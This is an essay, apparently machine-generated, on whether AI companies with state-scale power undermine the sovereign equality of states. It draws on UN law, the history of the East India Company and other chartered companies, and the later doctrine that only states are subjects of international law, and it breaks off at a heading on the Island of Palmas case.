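# Private Companies with State-Scale AI Power and the Sovereign Equality of States

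## Sovereign equality and the question that powerful companies raise

Sovereign equality is the rule of international law that every state has the same basic legal status and is subject to no other state's authority, whatever its size or power. It is the first principle listed in the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Only states have this status. The law treats a company, however rich, as a private business that answers to some government. But a few private companies now build the most capable AI systems and own much of the computing infrastructure that other countries' governments and industries run on. This raises the question of whether a rule about equality among states still serves a purpose when some of the actors a small state depends on most are companies.

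### What the rule contains

Article 2(1) of the Charter is one sentence long. It rests the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and the drafters left the phrase undefined. A definition followed twenty-five years later in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), usually known as the Friendly Relations Declaration. The Assembly gave sovereign equality six elements:

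- States are juridically equal.
- Each has the rights that go with full sovereignty.
- Each must respect the personality of the others, meaning their existence as separate legal persons.
- The territory and political independence of each are inviolable.
- Each may freely choose its political, social, economic and cultural systems.
- Each must carry out its international obligations in good faith and live in peace with the rest.

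The members accepted this resolution unanimously and declared its contents to be basic principles of international law, although an Assembly resolution is not a treaty. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, trace most of the list to a draft from the San Francisco conference of 1945, where governments negotiated the Charter. The only substantive addition was a state's freedom to choose its own systems, which came from the socialist and developing states. Company power also affects this element most directly, because a government that takes orders from no other government may still find that its economic choices depend on a supplier.

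*A political theory of state equality* (Green, 2023) uses a 1920 definition of juridical equality, under which states are equal before the law and have an equal capacity for rights. States with the same capacity can still hold different rights. San Marino, a landlocked republic of about 34,000 people, has no coastal waters to control, while France has vast ones, but the same rules would apply to San Marino if it had a coast.

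France and San Marino also show how legal status, power and influence over the rules differ from one another. The two countries have the same legal status, since each has one vote in the General Assembly, each is a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and neither country's courts may try the other for its sovereign acts. France is far more powerful, with nuclear weapons and some 68 million people. It also has more influence over the rules at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where votes follow financial contributions and France has many times as many votes as San Marino.

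People have long confused equal status with equal power. In the 1790s the German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens opposed a French proposal to declare all peoples equal and sovereign, partly on the grounds, as Koskenniemi and Kari retell it, that San Marino's representative would never be the equal of the French ambassador. He was plainly right about power, but this did not refute what Emer de Vattel, the Swiss author of the century's standard work on the law of nations, had claimed in 1758. Vattel wrote that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as a great kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. Status can even bring a little influence, since small states can take large ones to court and bargain with their votes, though Green treats this as a result of equality and not as part of its foundation.

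The Security Council is the standing exception to sovereign equality. Under the United Nations Charter it has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia (in the seat the text still assigns to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Except on procedural questions, a decision needs nine votes, and any one of the five can block it by voting against. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but it may vote on sanctions or military force. The Council's decisions bind every member of the United Nations, so San Marino must carry out decisions on which it usually has no vote. The other members cannot remove the veto on their own, because an amendment to the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members.

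Smaller states foresaw this, and in January 1945 the Dutch government complained that the plan would turn small states' inferiority in fact into inferiority in law. Turkey wanted the General Assembly to have the last word on peace and security. According to Koskenniemi and Kari, the smaller states gave way because the great powers would not have joined on other terms. *Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) describes how a legal order built on sovereign equality has accommodated great powers since the early nineteenth century. But states granted the veto to other states by treaty, whereas a company with more power over San Marino than France has would hold its position without any treaty.

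### What the rule is for

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, doubted that the phrase meant very much. In October 1943 the Allies had promised a post-war organisation based on the sovereign equality of peace-loving states, and Kelsen took the promise apart in *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization* (1944). Sovereignty, he argued, cannot mean freedom from all higher authority, because states are under international law. It can only mean that no state is under another. Equality came down to the principle that under the same conditions states have the same rights and duties, and he thought this nearly empty. A rule that gave privileges to great powers alone would satisfy it, so long as any state that became a great power received them too. (The veto fails even that test, since the Charter lists its five holders by name.)

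Kelsen did have a use for the principle of sovereign equality. In the passages that Koskenniemi and Kari quote, he proposed an organisation whose main organ would be a court with compulsory jurisdiction. A state that answers to an impartial court, under the law that applies to everyone, has not submitted to another state. He warned that if governments rejected even this in the name of sovereign equality, the coming peace would be a short armistice between two world wars. Governments did reject it, and a state still has to consent before the International Court of Justice can decide a case against it.

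Sovereign equality protects consent, among other things. If no state has authority over another, new obligations have to come mainly from agreement, so a weak state can refuse a treaty that a strong one wants. The refusal may have serious consequences for the weak state, but it is legally effective.

Peaceful coexistence is another reason for sovereign equality. Koskenniemi and Kari argue that states share no common idea of justice and do not trust one another to apply one. A rule that treats every state alike means nobody has to judge who deserves what. But the rule is both too broad and too narrow, because it gives full protection to a brutal dictatorship but not to Palestine, Western Sahara or Tibet, which Koskenniemi and Kari give as examples of communities relevantly like states.

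For the argument about companies, the most important purpose of sovereign equality is to protect a people's self-government. Roth (2004), in *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, holds that sovereignty belongs to the political community as a whole and never to a particular government. Other states must generally respect the outcome of that community's internal politics, because its statehood is presumed to fulfil its people's right to determine their own affairs. One objection is that many peoples determine very little because their rulers do not let them. Roth answers that governments disagree, within limits that have narrowed since 1945, about what a just political order looks like, and that the law accommodates this disagreement, often at the expense of other values. This argument defends a space in which people might govern themselves, but it does not show that they do, and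 Roth does not claim that the presumption always holds.

Green asks whether the rule needs purposes of this kind. Green thinks the popular view, that state equality is a legal fiction justified by its effects, chiefly peace and security, is incomplete. On Green's account, states are equal because each is a political community, a place where people carry on politics together. That activity has value even where the government is unjust, since much of the politics worth having is a response to injustice.

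If sovereign equality is a useful fiction, a large enough shift of power to companies could make it useless. If it rests on the kind of community a state is, San Marino keeps its claim to respect however strong a company becomes, and the company gains no claim to equal rank by growing, because it is not that kind of community.

### Legal persons that are not states

Actors other than states can have international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights or duties directly under international law. This personality comes in degrees, and the classic authority on it is the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. After assassins killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator, in Jerusalem in September 1948, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a government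 responsible for an injury to a UN agent. States could already bring such claims against each other, but it was unsettled whether the UN could.

The judges found no answer in the text of the Charter, so they reasoned from what the member states had set up the UN to do. The members had given it organs and tasks, promised to assist it, granted it legal capacity and immunities on their territory, and made agreements with it. The judges concluded that it must be an international person, because it could not do its work if every claim required joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. They also held that the subjects of a legal system can differ in kind and in the extent of their rights, and that their nature "depends upon the needs of the community". The UN is neither a state nor a "super-State", and it has the rights and duties that its purposes and functions require, while a state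 has all those that international law recognises.

The Court's opinion on the UN's legal personality shows that the law can recognise a new kind of subject, with rights and duties suited to it, without treating it as a state. Because the opinion ties recognition to the needs of the community, it could be read as supporting recognition of companies that run essential systems, which the community now needs some way to deal with. But the Court based the UN's personality on functions that states had entrusted to it, not on its power, and no group of states has entrusted public functions of that kind to an AI company. States did once give such functions to company-states, the chartered trading companies that governed people and territory.

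For now, a company has few rights under international law. It cannot join the United Nations or vote in the General Assembly, because the UN Charter opens membership only to states. It cannot be a party to a case before the International Court of Justice. It has no immunity of its own, so a foreign court can hear a claim against it much as it would against any other private defendant. It can sign contracts with governments but has no general power to make treaties. Its one real advantage is that many investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against governments before arbitrators. International law also places few duties on companies directly, rather than through a state's domestic law.

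Suppose that a French company ran the San Marino government's computer systems and threatened to switch them off unless parliament dropped a new tax. If France had made the threat, San Marino could cite the Friendly Relations Declaration, in which the UN General Assembly barred states from using economic measures to coerce another state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. But that prohibition applies only to states, so San Marino would have to bring any claim under international law against France. It could argue attribution, meaning that the company's conduct legally counts as France's own, or that France had failed in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its control from harming other states. The first argument fails if France knew nothing of the threat. The second is uncertain, because it is far from clear that the duty covers harm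 caused by refusing to keep supplying a service. San Marino might still sue the company for breach of contract if the contract forbade the shutdown.

### Three different charges

AI makes the example urgent now. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run them. A company's home state is the state where it is incorporated or based and whose law it must obey first. A dependent state is one that relies on foreign companies for AI models, cloud services or compute that it cannot soon replace. Large countries can be dependent states too, including permanent members of the Security Council.

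Critics who say that powerful AI companies have made sovereign equality outdated may mean that the rule does not match the facts, that it is incomplete, or that it is pointless. Different evidence supports each charge, and each calls for a different remedy.

The charge that sovereign equality is false is the easiest to answer. States are not equal in power, but no one who drafted the rule thought they were, and the 1970 definition grants equality "notwithstanding differences of an economic, social, political or other nature". Roth argues that law sets standards for judging what effective actors do, and that their success does not by itself change those standards. The charge is stronger against the state-centric premise, the assumption that states are the units whose power and consent international law must organise, because that premise is partly a claim about the world and could turn out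 to be wrong. The premise has a wide reach, since sovereign equality is a tenet of much international relations theory as well as of law (Viola, Snidal and Zürn 2015).

A critic who calls the rule incomplete accepts it for relations between states but objects that it doesn't cover other actors able to do what it forbids states to do. The objection based on the imagined threat to San Marino is of this kind. The remedy is to add duties for companies or impose stricter duties on their home states.

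The most serious charge against sovereign equality is that it is pointless, and this is also the hardest charge to prove. Every government might fully respect San Marino's independence while its people could decide nothing important, because a supplier could overrule them. But a critic would have to show separately, for each purpose of the rule, that the rule is pointless. A company that withdraws a service may badly damage a state's self-government without harming coexistence among states, since it has not started a war. Figures for the company's wealth would prove very little. Proof that it could interfere would count for more, at least for those who hold that being exposed to another's unchecked power, which political theorists call domination, is a loss even when nobody uses the power. The critic would also have to explain why San Marino should not mind losing the rule. If San Marino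 would be worse off with both France and the company free to dictate to it than with the company alone, the rule that restrains France is worth keeping.

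## Trading companies that ruled territory, 1600 to 1874

The two largest company-states were the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered on 31 December 1600, and the Dutch East India Company (VOC), founded in 1602. Both set out to buy spices. The English company ended up ruling most of India, and writers on AI cite it more than any other precedent. Its value as a precedent depends on where its powers came from and how it lost them.

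### Powers granted by charter

A charter was a sovereign's written grant that created a corporation and set out what it could do. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, granted the VOC a charter that dealt mostly with shares, audits and warehouse fees. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a short online history, traces the VOC's sovereign powers to a single article of the charter. According to *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009), the charter let the VOC make agreements in the name of the States General with princes east of the Cape of Good Hope. The VOC could also build forts, appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges.

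The States General kept some control over the powers it had lent the VOC. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to it as well as to the VOC, and the VOC had to submit its appointments for approval. The States General also invested the 25,000 pounds it charged for the charter in the VOC's first ten-year account, so it shared in the profits and losses. But it could not use the VOC's ships or cannon without the VOC's consent. In the Island of Palmas case of 1928, an arbitrator treated the VOC's acts as acts of the Dutch state.

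The English company started with much less. Private merchants formed it for themselves, whereas Dutch officials had created the VOC by forcing smaller firms to merge. *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922), a legal history by a former member of the government there, describes what Elizabeth granted. For fifteen years, nobody else in England could trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan without the Company's licence. The Company could make reasonable rules for its own staff, consistent with English law, and enforce them with fines and imprisonment. A commander needed a separate royal commission for each voyage to impose martial law at sea, until 1615, when James I let the Company issue these commissions itself.

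The later Stuart kings gave the Company its larger powers. In 1661 Charles II let it command its own fortresses, send out warships and soldiers, and make war or peace with any non-Christian people in the places where it traded. The governor and council of each settlement could now judge civil and criminal cases under English law. According to *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History*, this jurisdiction covered everyone who lived under the Company, whatever their origin. The courts were slow to follow, and the governor of Madras and his council resolved only in 1678 to sit in the fort's chapel on Wednesdays and Saturdays to hear cases.

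In 1669 Charles handed Bombay, part of his Portuguese wife's dowry, to the Company for a rent of £10 a year, and in 1677 he let it mint coins there. By 1687 the Company was issuing charters of its own. It created a town corporation at Madras, with a mayor, twelve aldermen and the power to tax residents for a jail and a school. The King's cabinet had discussed whether this charter should carry the royal seal or the Company's. The Company's governor argued for the Company's seal, because officials with a royal commission would have "the wind of extraordinary honour in their heads" and he would have to remove them.

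### Layered sovereignty

European rulers in this period shared public powers among ship captains, towns, colonial governors and trading companies, and several authorities could hold valid claims in the same place. Historians call this layered sovereignty. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) describes it as an order in which rulers could divide authority and no layer clearly stood above the others. Few people at the time would therefore have described a company that ruled territory as turning into a state. Some theorists did reject divided sovereignty. The French jurist Jean Bodin had argued in 1576 that a power is no mark of sovereignty if a ruler can share it with subjects, and Thomas Hobbes agreed in the next century that sovereignty is indivisible. But they were proposing a remedy for disorder more than describing how Europe worked.

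The Company was the King's subject in England and traded in India by permission of the Mughal emperor, whom it treated with formal deference. It also used each superior against the other. Directors told their agents to take Mughal grants in the name of the Company only, not the English nation, so that the English government could not claim jurisdiction through them. In 1686 they held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament did not extend beyond England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed.

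The Crown kept legal authority over the Company. When Charles II widened the Company's war powers in 1683, he reserved the "sovereign right, powers, and dominion" over its forts, as Ilbert records, and he could make war or peace himself whenever he chose. Distance considerably weakened this control. A voyage between England and Asia took about five months, so a war might end before London's order forbidding it arrived.

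In *East India Company v. Sandys* (1683–84), an English court had to decide whose power the Company was using. The Company had sued Thomas Sandys, a merchant who planned a voyage east without its licence. Sandys argued that the Company's monopoly was void at common law. The Company answered that it, and not the Crown, kept up the forts, soldiers and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. Sandys's side replied that a body with such responsibilities was a sort of republic, and that its existence altered the English constitution. The Company won, but Lord Chief Justice Jeffreys held that the King alone had power over this trade, as over war and peace, and that the Company's authority came from him. The judgment ended with a remark, citing the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, that the Company had held the trade for nearly a century and that possession would in time give a right.

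The King's part in this ended soon after the Revolution of 1688. After the Company had the ship *Redbridge* detained in the Thames, the House of Commons resolved in January 1694 that all English subjects could trade to the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. From then on the Company had to get its privileges from Parliament, and it usually paid for them with loans to the government. A rival company obtained a charter in 1698 by lending £2 million at 8 per cent. When the two merged a decade later, the merged company lent another £1.2 million, interest-free, to keep the monopoly.

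### From Plassey to dissolution

The directors wanted territory for its taxes well before they had much of it. In 1689 they declared that revenue deserved as much care as trade, because "'tis that must make us a nation in India". They got their chance in Bengal after its nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey that June. In 1765 the Company obtained from the Mughal emperor the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring Bihar and Orissa. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together, with twenty million subjects, an income of five to six million pounds a year and an army of fifty thousand.

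Three years later the Company was asking for a bailout. Wars, corruption and the loss of American tea sales to smugglers had drained its finances, and a famine in Bengal, made worse by the Company's negligence, had killed perhaps a fifth of the province's people. Parliament could not easily let the Company fail, because its stock supported public credit and about 40 per cent of MPs owned shares in it. William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, recounts the episode in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (DT Next, first published in the *New York Times* in August 2026).

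Parliament therefore lent the Company £1.4 million and took some control of it in exchange. The Regulating Act of 1773 put the government of Bengal under a governor-general and set up a royal court at Calcutta. Parliament also resolved that the Company's military and civil powers belonged by right to the state, but the prime minister, Lord North, chose not to press for a decision on who owned Bengal. Pitt's India Act of 1784 placed a Board of Control of six commissioners over the Company's government, kept the directors beneath it, and forbade further schemes of conquest. The conquests continued, and by 1803 the Company had some 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army.

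Parliament ended the East India Company's trade before it ended its rule in India. In 1813 it opened the India trade to everyone, leaving the Company a monopoly only on trade with China, and in 1833 it ended the Company's trading altogether. For the next twenty-five years the Company only governed. In 1858, after the uprising of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's remaining powers and its army to the Crown. The Company was dissolved in 1874.

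### Whether the Company thought it was sovereign

To find out whether the Company's leaders thought their authority was borrowed, Srivastava used the minutes of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The twenty-four directors met three times a week, and their clerks recorded attendance, resolutions and votes, often with extracts from letters and drafts of petitions. Srivastava explains in an online appendix that she photographed the minutes of 14,400 meetings at the British Library in 2015 and 2016 and added 2,340 more from a commercial digital collection in 2021. Software could not read the handwriting, so she worked through the images herself over three years. She skimmed the original 14,400, with some help from the Company's indexes. She read in full the 600 special shareholder sessions that were not elections, because shareholders had to approve every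 charter and change of policy.

Srivastava learned from the 600 sessions that directors made claims about their authority in the language of "rights", so she looked for that word in the rest. Searching for "sovereignty" would have missed most of what she wanted because its use was not yet settled. She counted a discussion each time the Company's sovereign rights came up as an item of business. Between 1750 and 1775, the count jumped around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch, rose again when the Company took over Bengal's taxes, and peaked in 1773, the year of the Regulating Act.

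The content of the claims changed too. When the directors petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In 1772 they spoke only of rights. Company officials in India went further. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, argued that the Company's rights over Benares, a territory it had acquired from an Indian ruler, came from the law and custom of the Mughal empire, not from any Act of Parliament. Srivastava calls this change a "sovereign awakening" and attributes it largely to war. Each peace negotiation forced the Company to state what it had authority over, and its leaders gradually came to treat that authority as their own.

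Srivastava argues that this pushed the British state towards indivisible sovereignty. Politicians could tolerate vague, overlapping authority while the Company claimed only the powers they had delegated to it, but a London-based company that claimed sovereignty in its own right was a rival. Her main source is Edmund Burke, the member of Parliament who led the impeachment of Hastings in a trial that lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. Burke called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". In line with Bodin's doctrine from two centuries earlier, he argued that Parliament had never delegated supreme power, and that Hastings was claiming the very power of the sovereign that called him to account.

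Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), explain company-states by their usefulness to rulers, who could pursue distant trade and conquest through them without paying for it or running it directly. Srivastava is responding to scholarship, including their book, which holds that the companies' misrule led people to distinguish more firmly between public and private, and that by the 1800s states no longer needed such substitutes. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a government long before Plassey, whereas Ilbert considers it primarily a trader until 1765. Much of the evidence about the Company's behaviour in the 1680s comes from Stern's work.

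These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Company was governing people by the 1680s, as Stern holds, but the judgment in *Sandys* still traced the Company's power to the King. Phillips and Sharman explain why kings delegated such power and why their successors stopped. Srivastava adds that by 1773 the Company was disputing that its power had been delegated.

The minutes support that last step less firmly than the others. Directors facing a bill to take away their powers will talk about their rights whether they think those rights come from conquest or from a royal charter, so the peak in 1773 doesn't show which they believed. Srivastava acknowledges that the directors still based their claim on the charter, and their petition asked "with all humility" for the benefit of the law of the land. A town or a university might have defended its charter in much the same words. The bolder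 statements come from Clive and Hastings, who both had to defend their conduct before Parliament.

Minutes are not transcripts, so they also show little of the argument behind a decision. Srivastava partly made up for this by following contested votes, written dissents and the length of shareholder sessions. On Hastings's trial, the directors recorded almost nothing beyond requests for documents and witnesses, possibly because the prosecution and the Board of Control could read what they wrote. One company's records also cannot establish why a state changed its idea of sovereignty. That would require ministers' papers and a comparison with the VOC, which the Dutch government took over in the 1790s. If the VOC never claimed sovereignty as its own and lost its powers anyway, the awakening matters less. The minutes contain even less about how the people of Bengal, who paid the taxes, regarded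 the Company's authority.

### AI companies compared, power by power

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that frontier AI laboratories are repeating the Company's path from supporting trade to governing in practice. They supply models to countries that cannot audit, replicate or refuse them. In the paper's "Dependency Erosion Pipeline", a country comes to rely on the technology, the supplier gains the power to set norms, and the country loses its "cognitive sovereignty", which is roughly its control over its own thinking and decisions. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) similarly predicts that space companies will gradually acquire governance-like functions in places that states cannot effectively control. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) calls today's private power the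 "AI Raj", after the name for British rule in India.

The clearest difference between the Company and today's technology companies is that the Company had an army. Dalrymple makes the comparison as forcefully as anyone, but he grants that technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. He replies that armies increasingly depend on them, citing the role of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network in Ukraine. That dependence gives them real military influence, but a supplier can only withhold its service from someone who wants it, whereas the Company could attack people who wanted nothing from it. The nawab of Bengal lost a battle and his throne when he tried to drive the Company out, while a government that bans a foreign AI model loses the use of that model.

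This history is a problem for the pipeline in *The Invisible Charter*. The East India Company won Bengal in a war, under powers that the Crown had granted almost a century earlier, and no stage of the pipeline corresponds to that war. Bengal's reliance on the Company's goods was not the cause. If anything, the Company relied on Bengal, whose exports made up 70 per cent of its trade by the late 1720s. A defender of the paper could reply that control of an essential service can now compel a government without force, which may be true, but the Company's history is not evidence for it.

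*Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) points out that technology companies control no territory and depend on states for legal and operational support. A data centre stands on land where a government makes the law and can send in the police. The East India Company's first trading posts were in much the same position, so an AI company looks more like the Company in 1620 than in 1770. Anyone who thinks AI companies will go on to rule territory has to explain how they would acquire it, as the Company acquired Bombay.

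Taxes mattered to the Company because they made it less dependent on its customers. In 1689 its directors said that revenue "must maintain our force when twenty accidents may interrupt our trade". AI companies charge fees, and a customer who cancels at the end of a contract owes nothing more. A government with only one possible supplier may see little difference between a fee and a tax when the price goes up. But a competitor can undercut an AI company's fees, whereas none could offer the peasants of Bengal lower taxes.

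The closest thing to a company court today is probably the Oversight Board, which Facebook created in 2020 to review its content decisions. It can't fine or imprison anyone, as the Company's courts could, but it resembles them in who controls the judges. Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Something similar happened in the 1680s at Surat, on India's west coast, when John St. John, a judge with a royal commission, fell out with the Company's governor. The governor limited St. John's jurisdiction to maritime cases and appointed someone else to hear civil ones. Parliament's royal court at Calcutta, whose judges did not answer to the Company, came only in the following century.

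The Company conducted diplomacy much as a state would. During a war of 1749–54, it secretly negotiated with its French counterpart over territory, prisoners and the recognition of other rulers. AI companies also deal directly with governments, but through contracts rather than treaties. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that states draw their authority from democratic legitimacy, territory and coercive power, none of which OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have. It argues that such companies can still make one version of the technological future seem natural, as states have long done, but without a state's formal accountability. This is a serious charge, but it concerns influence over opinion, whereas the Company could rule Bengal without anyone there finding its rule natural.

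The comparison is strongest on control of something that others need. According to Dalrymple, the VOC had about 72 per cent of the seaborne trade around the Cape of Good Hope in the 1710s, the English company carried about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s, and SpaceX launched about three-quarters of what went into orbit in 2025. His comparison of Nvidia's market value with Germany's annual output is less useful, because market value reflects all of a company's expected profits, while annual output covers one year of a country's production. A high share gives any supplier bargaining power, but the trading companies backed theirs with force, whereas an AI company has to go to court if a customer breaks an exclusive contract. World History Commons describes dozens of treaties in which local rulers accepted the VOC's protection and pledged their nutmeg and clove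 harvests to it at a fixed price, after which the VOC could use force to defend its claim to the crop.

Oil companies may be a better comparison than the East India Company. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. In the "sovereign AI" projects that Nvidia promotes, companies supply the computing infrastructure and countries open up their land and resources to support it. Aramco's story about what oil would bring helped the company gain access to territory and helped the Saudi monarchy assert its own claim to that territory. The East India Company replaced governments it dealt with, whereas an oil company needs a government that can grant it land. Sovereign AI projects are closer to the oil arrangement, since the host government stays in office and often wants the deal, though it can still become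 dependent on the supplier.

AI companies also lack a charter, the document that gives *The Invisible Charter* its title. The Company's charter gave it power, but also gave Parliament a hold over it, because the charter expired. It came up for renewal about every twenty years, in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853, and on the last three occasions Parliament took something away from the Company. No government granted AI companies their present position for a fixed term, so a government that wants to limit them must pass a new law or use existing general ones. Dalrymple makes a related point about decisions of war and peace. He says the Company's directors had a charter and the Crown behind them, while Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, answers only to a share price and his own convictions. This overstates Musk's freedom, since SpaceX must obey American law, but nobody delegated such decisions to him.

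Writers disagree about the lesson of the Company's end. Dalrymple takes it as proof that states can master corporations when they have the nerve to legislate. *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, follows Adam Smith in blaming the Company's mixture of public and private power, and warns against public ownership in AI on that ground. The record partly supports both views, because the conquest of Bengal required both a company looking for revenue and a Crown that had let it raise troops. But both lessons concern the home state. When Britain took the Company's powers in 1858, it kept the Company's territory, and Dalrymple concedes that it went on exploiting India much as before. A home state's control over a powerful company therefore does little for a dependent state unless some rule also limits how the home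 state may use that control.

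## How international law came to count only states, 1880s to 1945

Seven years after the East India Company was dissolved, Britain chartered another company to govern territory in North Borneo. It then chartered several more in Africa, where it wanted to keep European rivals out without paying for an administration. In the same decades, legal writers settled on the doctrine that only states have rights and duties under international law, which left such companies with no standing of their own.

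### The last chartered companies

The Royal Niger Company started as a trading firm on the lower Niger and received its charter in July 1886, under its earlier name, the National African Company. The charter's first article, as printed in The Gazette, the government's official journal, let the company keep what local rulers had ceded to it, including powers of government and public order. *Europe and Africa*, a history of colonisation, adds that the company could judge British subjects and foreigners, make treaties with chiefs and collect customs duties. Hansard records that when a member of Parliament asked about the company's treaties in July 1899, the Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that there were "many hundreds".

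The Royal Niger Company had no right to a trade monopoly but tried to get one. According to Davidson in the library catalogue *Papers of the Royal Niger Company*, it kept out foreign competitors with high import tariffs and confiscated smuggled goods. It also moved into trade already run by African merchants, which led to fighting in several places, and Royal Navy gunboats joined punitive expeditions against the company's opponents. Britain took back the company's political powers in 1899, after two treaties with France about the region. *Europe and Africa* puts the compensation at up to £865,000.

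Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company received its charter in October 1889. Lord Sumner later explained the government's reasons in a decision of the Privy Council, the highest court for Britain's colonies (*In re Southern Rhodesia*, 1919). The promoters could have registered an ordinary company without permission, but the Colonial Secretary feared that such a company would follow its own policy, quarrel with African rulers and leave Britain to pay for the fighting. He thought a charter would give the government more control. The charter let the company acquire powers of government from local rulers, with ministers' approval, and the Crown could end those powers after twenty-five years.

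The most important ruler was Lobengula, king of the Matabele (now usually called the Ndebele). Britain had recognised him as an independent sovereign, and in 1889 the Colonial Secretary wrote to him that nobody could exercise jurisdiction in his country without his permission. In 1888 Lobengula granted a group of investors the right to mine, and in 1891 he granted a German financier the right to allot land. The company acquired both concessions, but neither gave it any power to govern. In 1893 Matabele warriors attacked the Mashona people living around the company's settlement at Victoria. The company raised a force that fought three battles with some help from Crown troops. Lobengula fled and died in January 1894.

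Twenty years later the settlers disputed the company's claim to own the land it had not yet granted. The company, the settlers, the African inhabitants and the Crown were all represented before the Privy Council, which reported in favour of the Crown in July 1918. The judges held that when a British chartered company conquers territory, it does so on the Crown's behalf, and the Crown's advisers decide what happens to the land. The company could normally expect repayment of what it had spent on governing. Lord Sumner dismissed as "fanciful" the suggestion that the company had merely restored order and taken the king's vacant place. The Crown therefore owned the country of a king it had recognised, as a result of a war the company had started. The company went on governing Southern Rhodesia until 1923, when the mostly white electorate got its own government.

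The International Association of the Congo was a private body that Leopold II controlled separately from his office as king of Belgium. Its agents collected agreements from chiefs along the Congo, much like the Niger company's agreements, which supported a British claim. But no government had chartered the association, so it had no state to act for. In April 1884 the United States recognised its flag, and European governments followed around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. The association became the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its sovereign. Its agreements with chiefs supported a new state, rather than an existing state's claim, because other governments had chosen to recognise one there. It could now make treaties as a state, and other states had to respect its territory. It kept this status until Belgium annexed it in 1908.

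### The doctrine and its reasons

Lassa Oppenheim gave the state-only doctrine its best-known English statement in *International Law. A Treatise* (1905; second edition 1912). He argued that all law rests on the common consent of the community that lives under it. The community under international law consists of states, which consent to rules by signing treaties or by following customs they regard as binding. He concluded that states "solely and exclusively" are the subjects of international law. In his view, even an ambassador has no rights under it. The host state instead owes a duty to the ambassador's home state, which it fulfils by granting the ambassador privileges in its own domestic law.

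Oppenheim derived the equality of states from the same premise. If international law comes from agreement among sovereign communities, it is a law between them and not above them, so they are legally equal. Someone who rejects this state-centric premise today therefore has to find another basis for sovereign equality.

The argument has a gap, because lawmakers can give rights to others. Parliament makes English law, which gives rights to people who have never sat in Parliament. States could likewise agree to give a company rights or duties directly, and the International Court of Justice accepted in 1949 that the United Nations had rights and duties of its own. Oppenheim knew that his claim was open to dispute. He listed three writers who disagreed, and he thought the claim important enough to repeat throughout the book.

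He also applied the doctrine to companies. A company might obtain land, and even sovereignty over it, from a people outside the "Family of Nations", his term for the states that had admitted one another as members. But this happened outside international law, which gave the company no protection. To gain protection, the company could declare a new state and ask for recognition, as happened in the Congo, or ask an existing state to treat the acquisition as made on that state's behalf. It could not remain a company and be sovereign in its own name, although the English jurist Travers Twiss and others had argued that it could.

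Mark Somos argues that Grotius, writing in the seventeenth century, allowed certain corporations, including the Dutch East India Company (VOC), to hold and exercise marks of sovereignty. If Somos is right, later lawyers chose to exclude companies, and the exclusion was not part of international law from the start.

Basing the law on the consent of a community also raises the question of who belongs to it. Kleinschmidt treats this as a serious difference between the nineteenth-century theorists and the natural-law writers before them. For Oppenheim, a new member had to be a "civilised" state in regular contact with the existing members, it had to accept the law, and the existing members had to accept the new state. Japan had qualified by the end of the nineteenth century, and Liberia and Haiti were members too. He considered China, Persia, Siam, Morocco and Abyssinia only partly members. He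 held that members had moral but not legal obligations towards states outside the community, and he admitted that their treatment of outsiders was often "arbitrary and barbarous".

Peoples whom Oppenheim classed as tribes had a still weaker position, because a member state could occupy their land as territory that belonged to no state. If a chief signed an agreement submitting to the newcomers, it had only moral value, and Oppenheim thought that chiefs seldom understood such agreements. The equality he derived from sovereignty thus applied only among member states and did not extend to most of Africa or much of Asia.

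### The Island of Palmas

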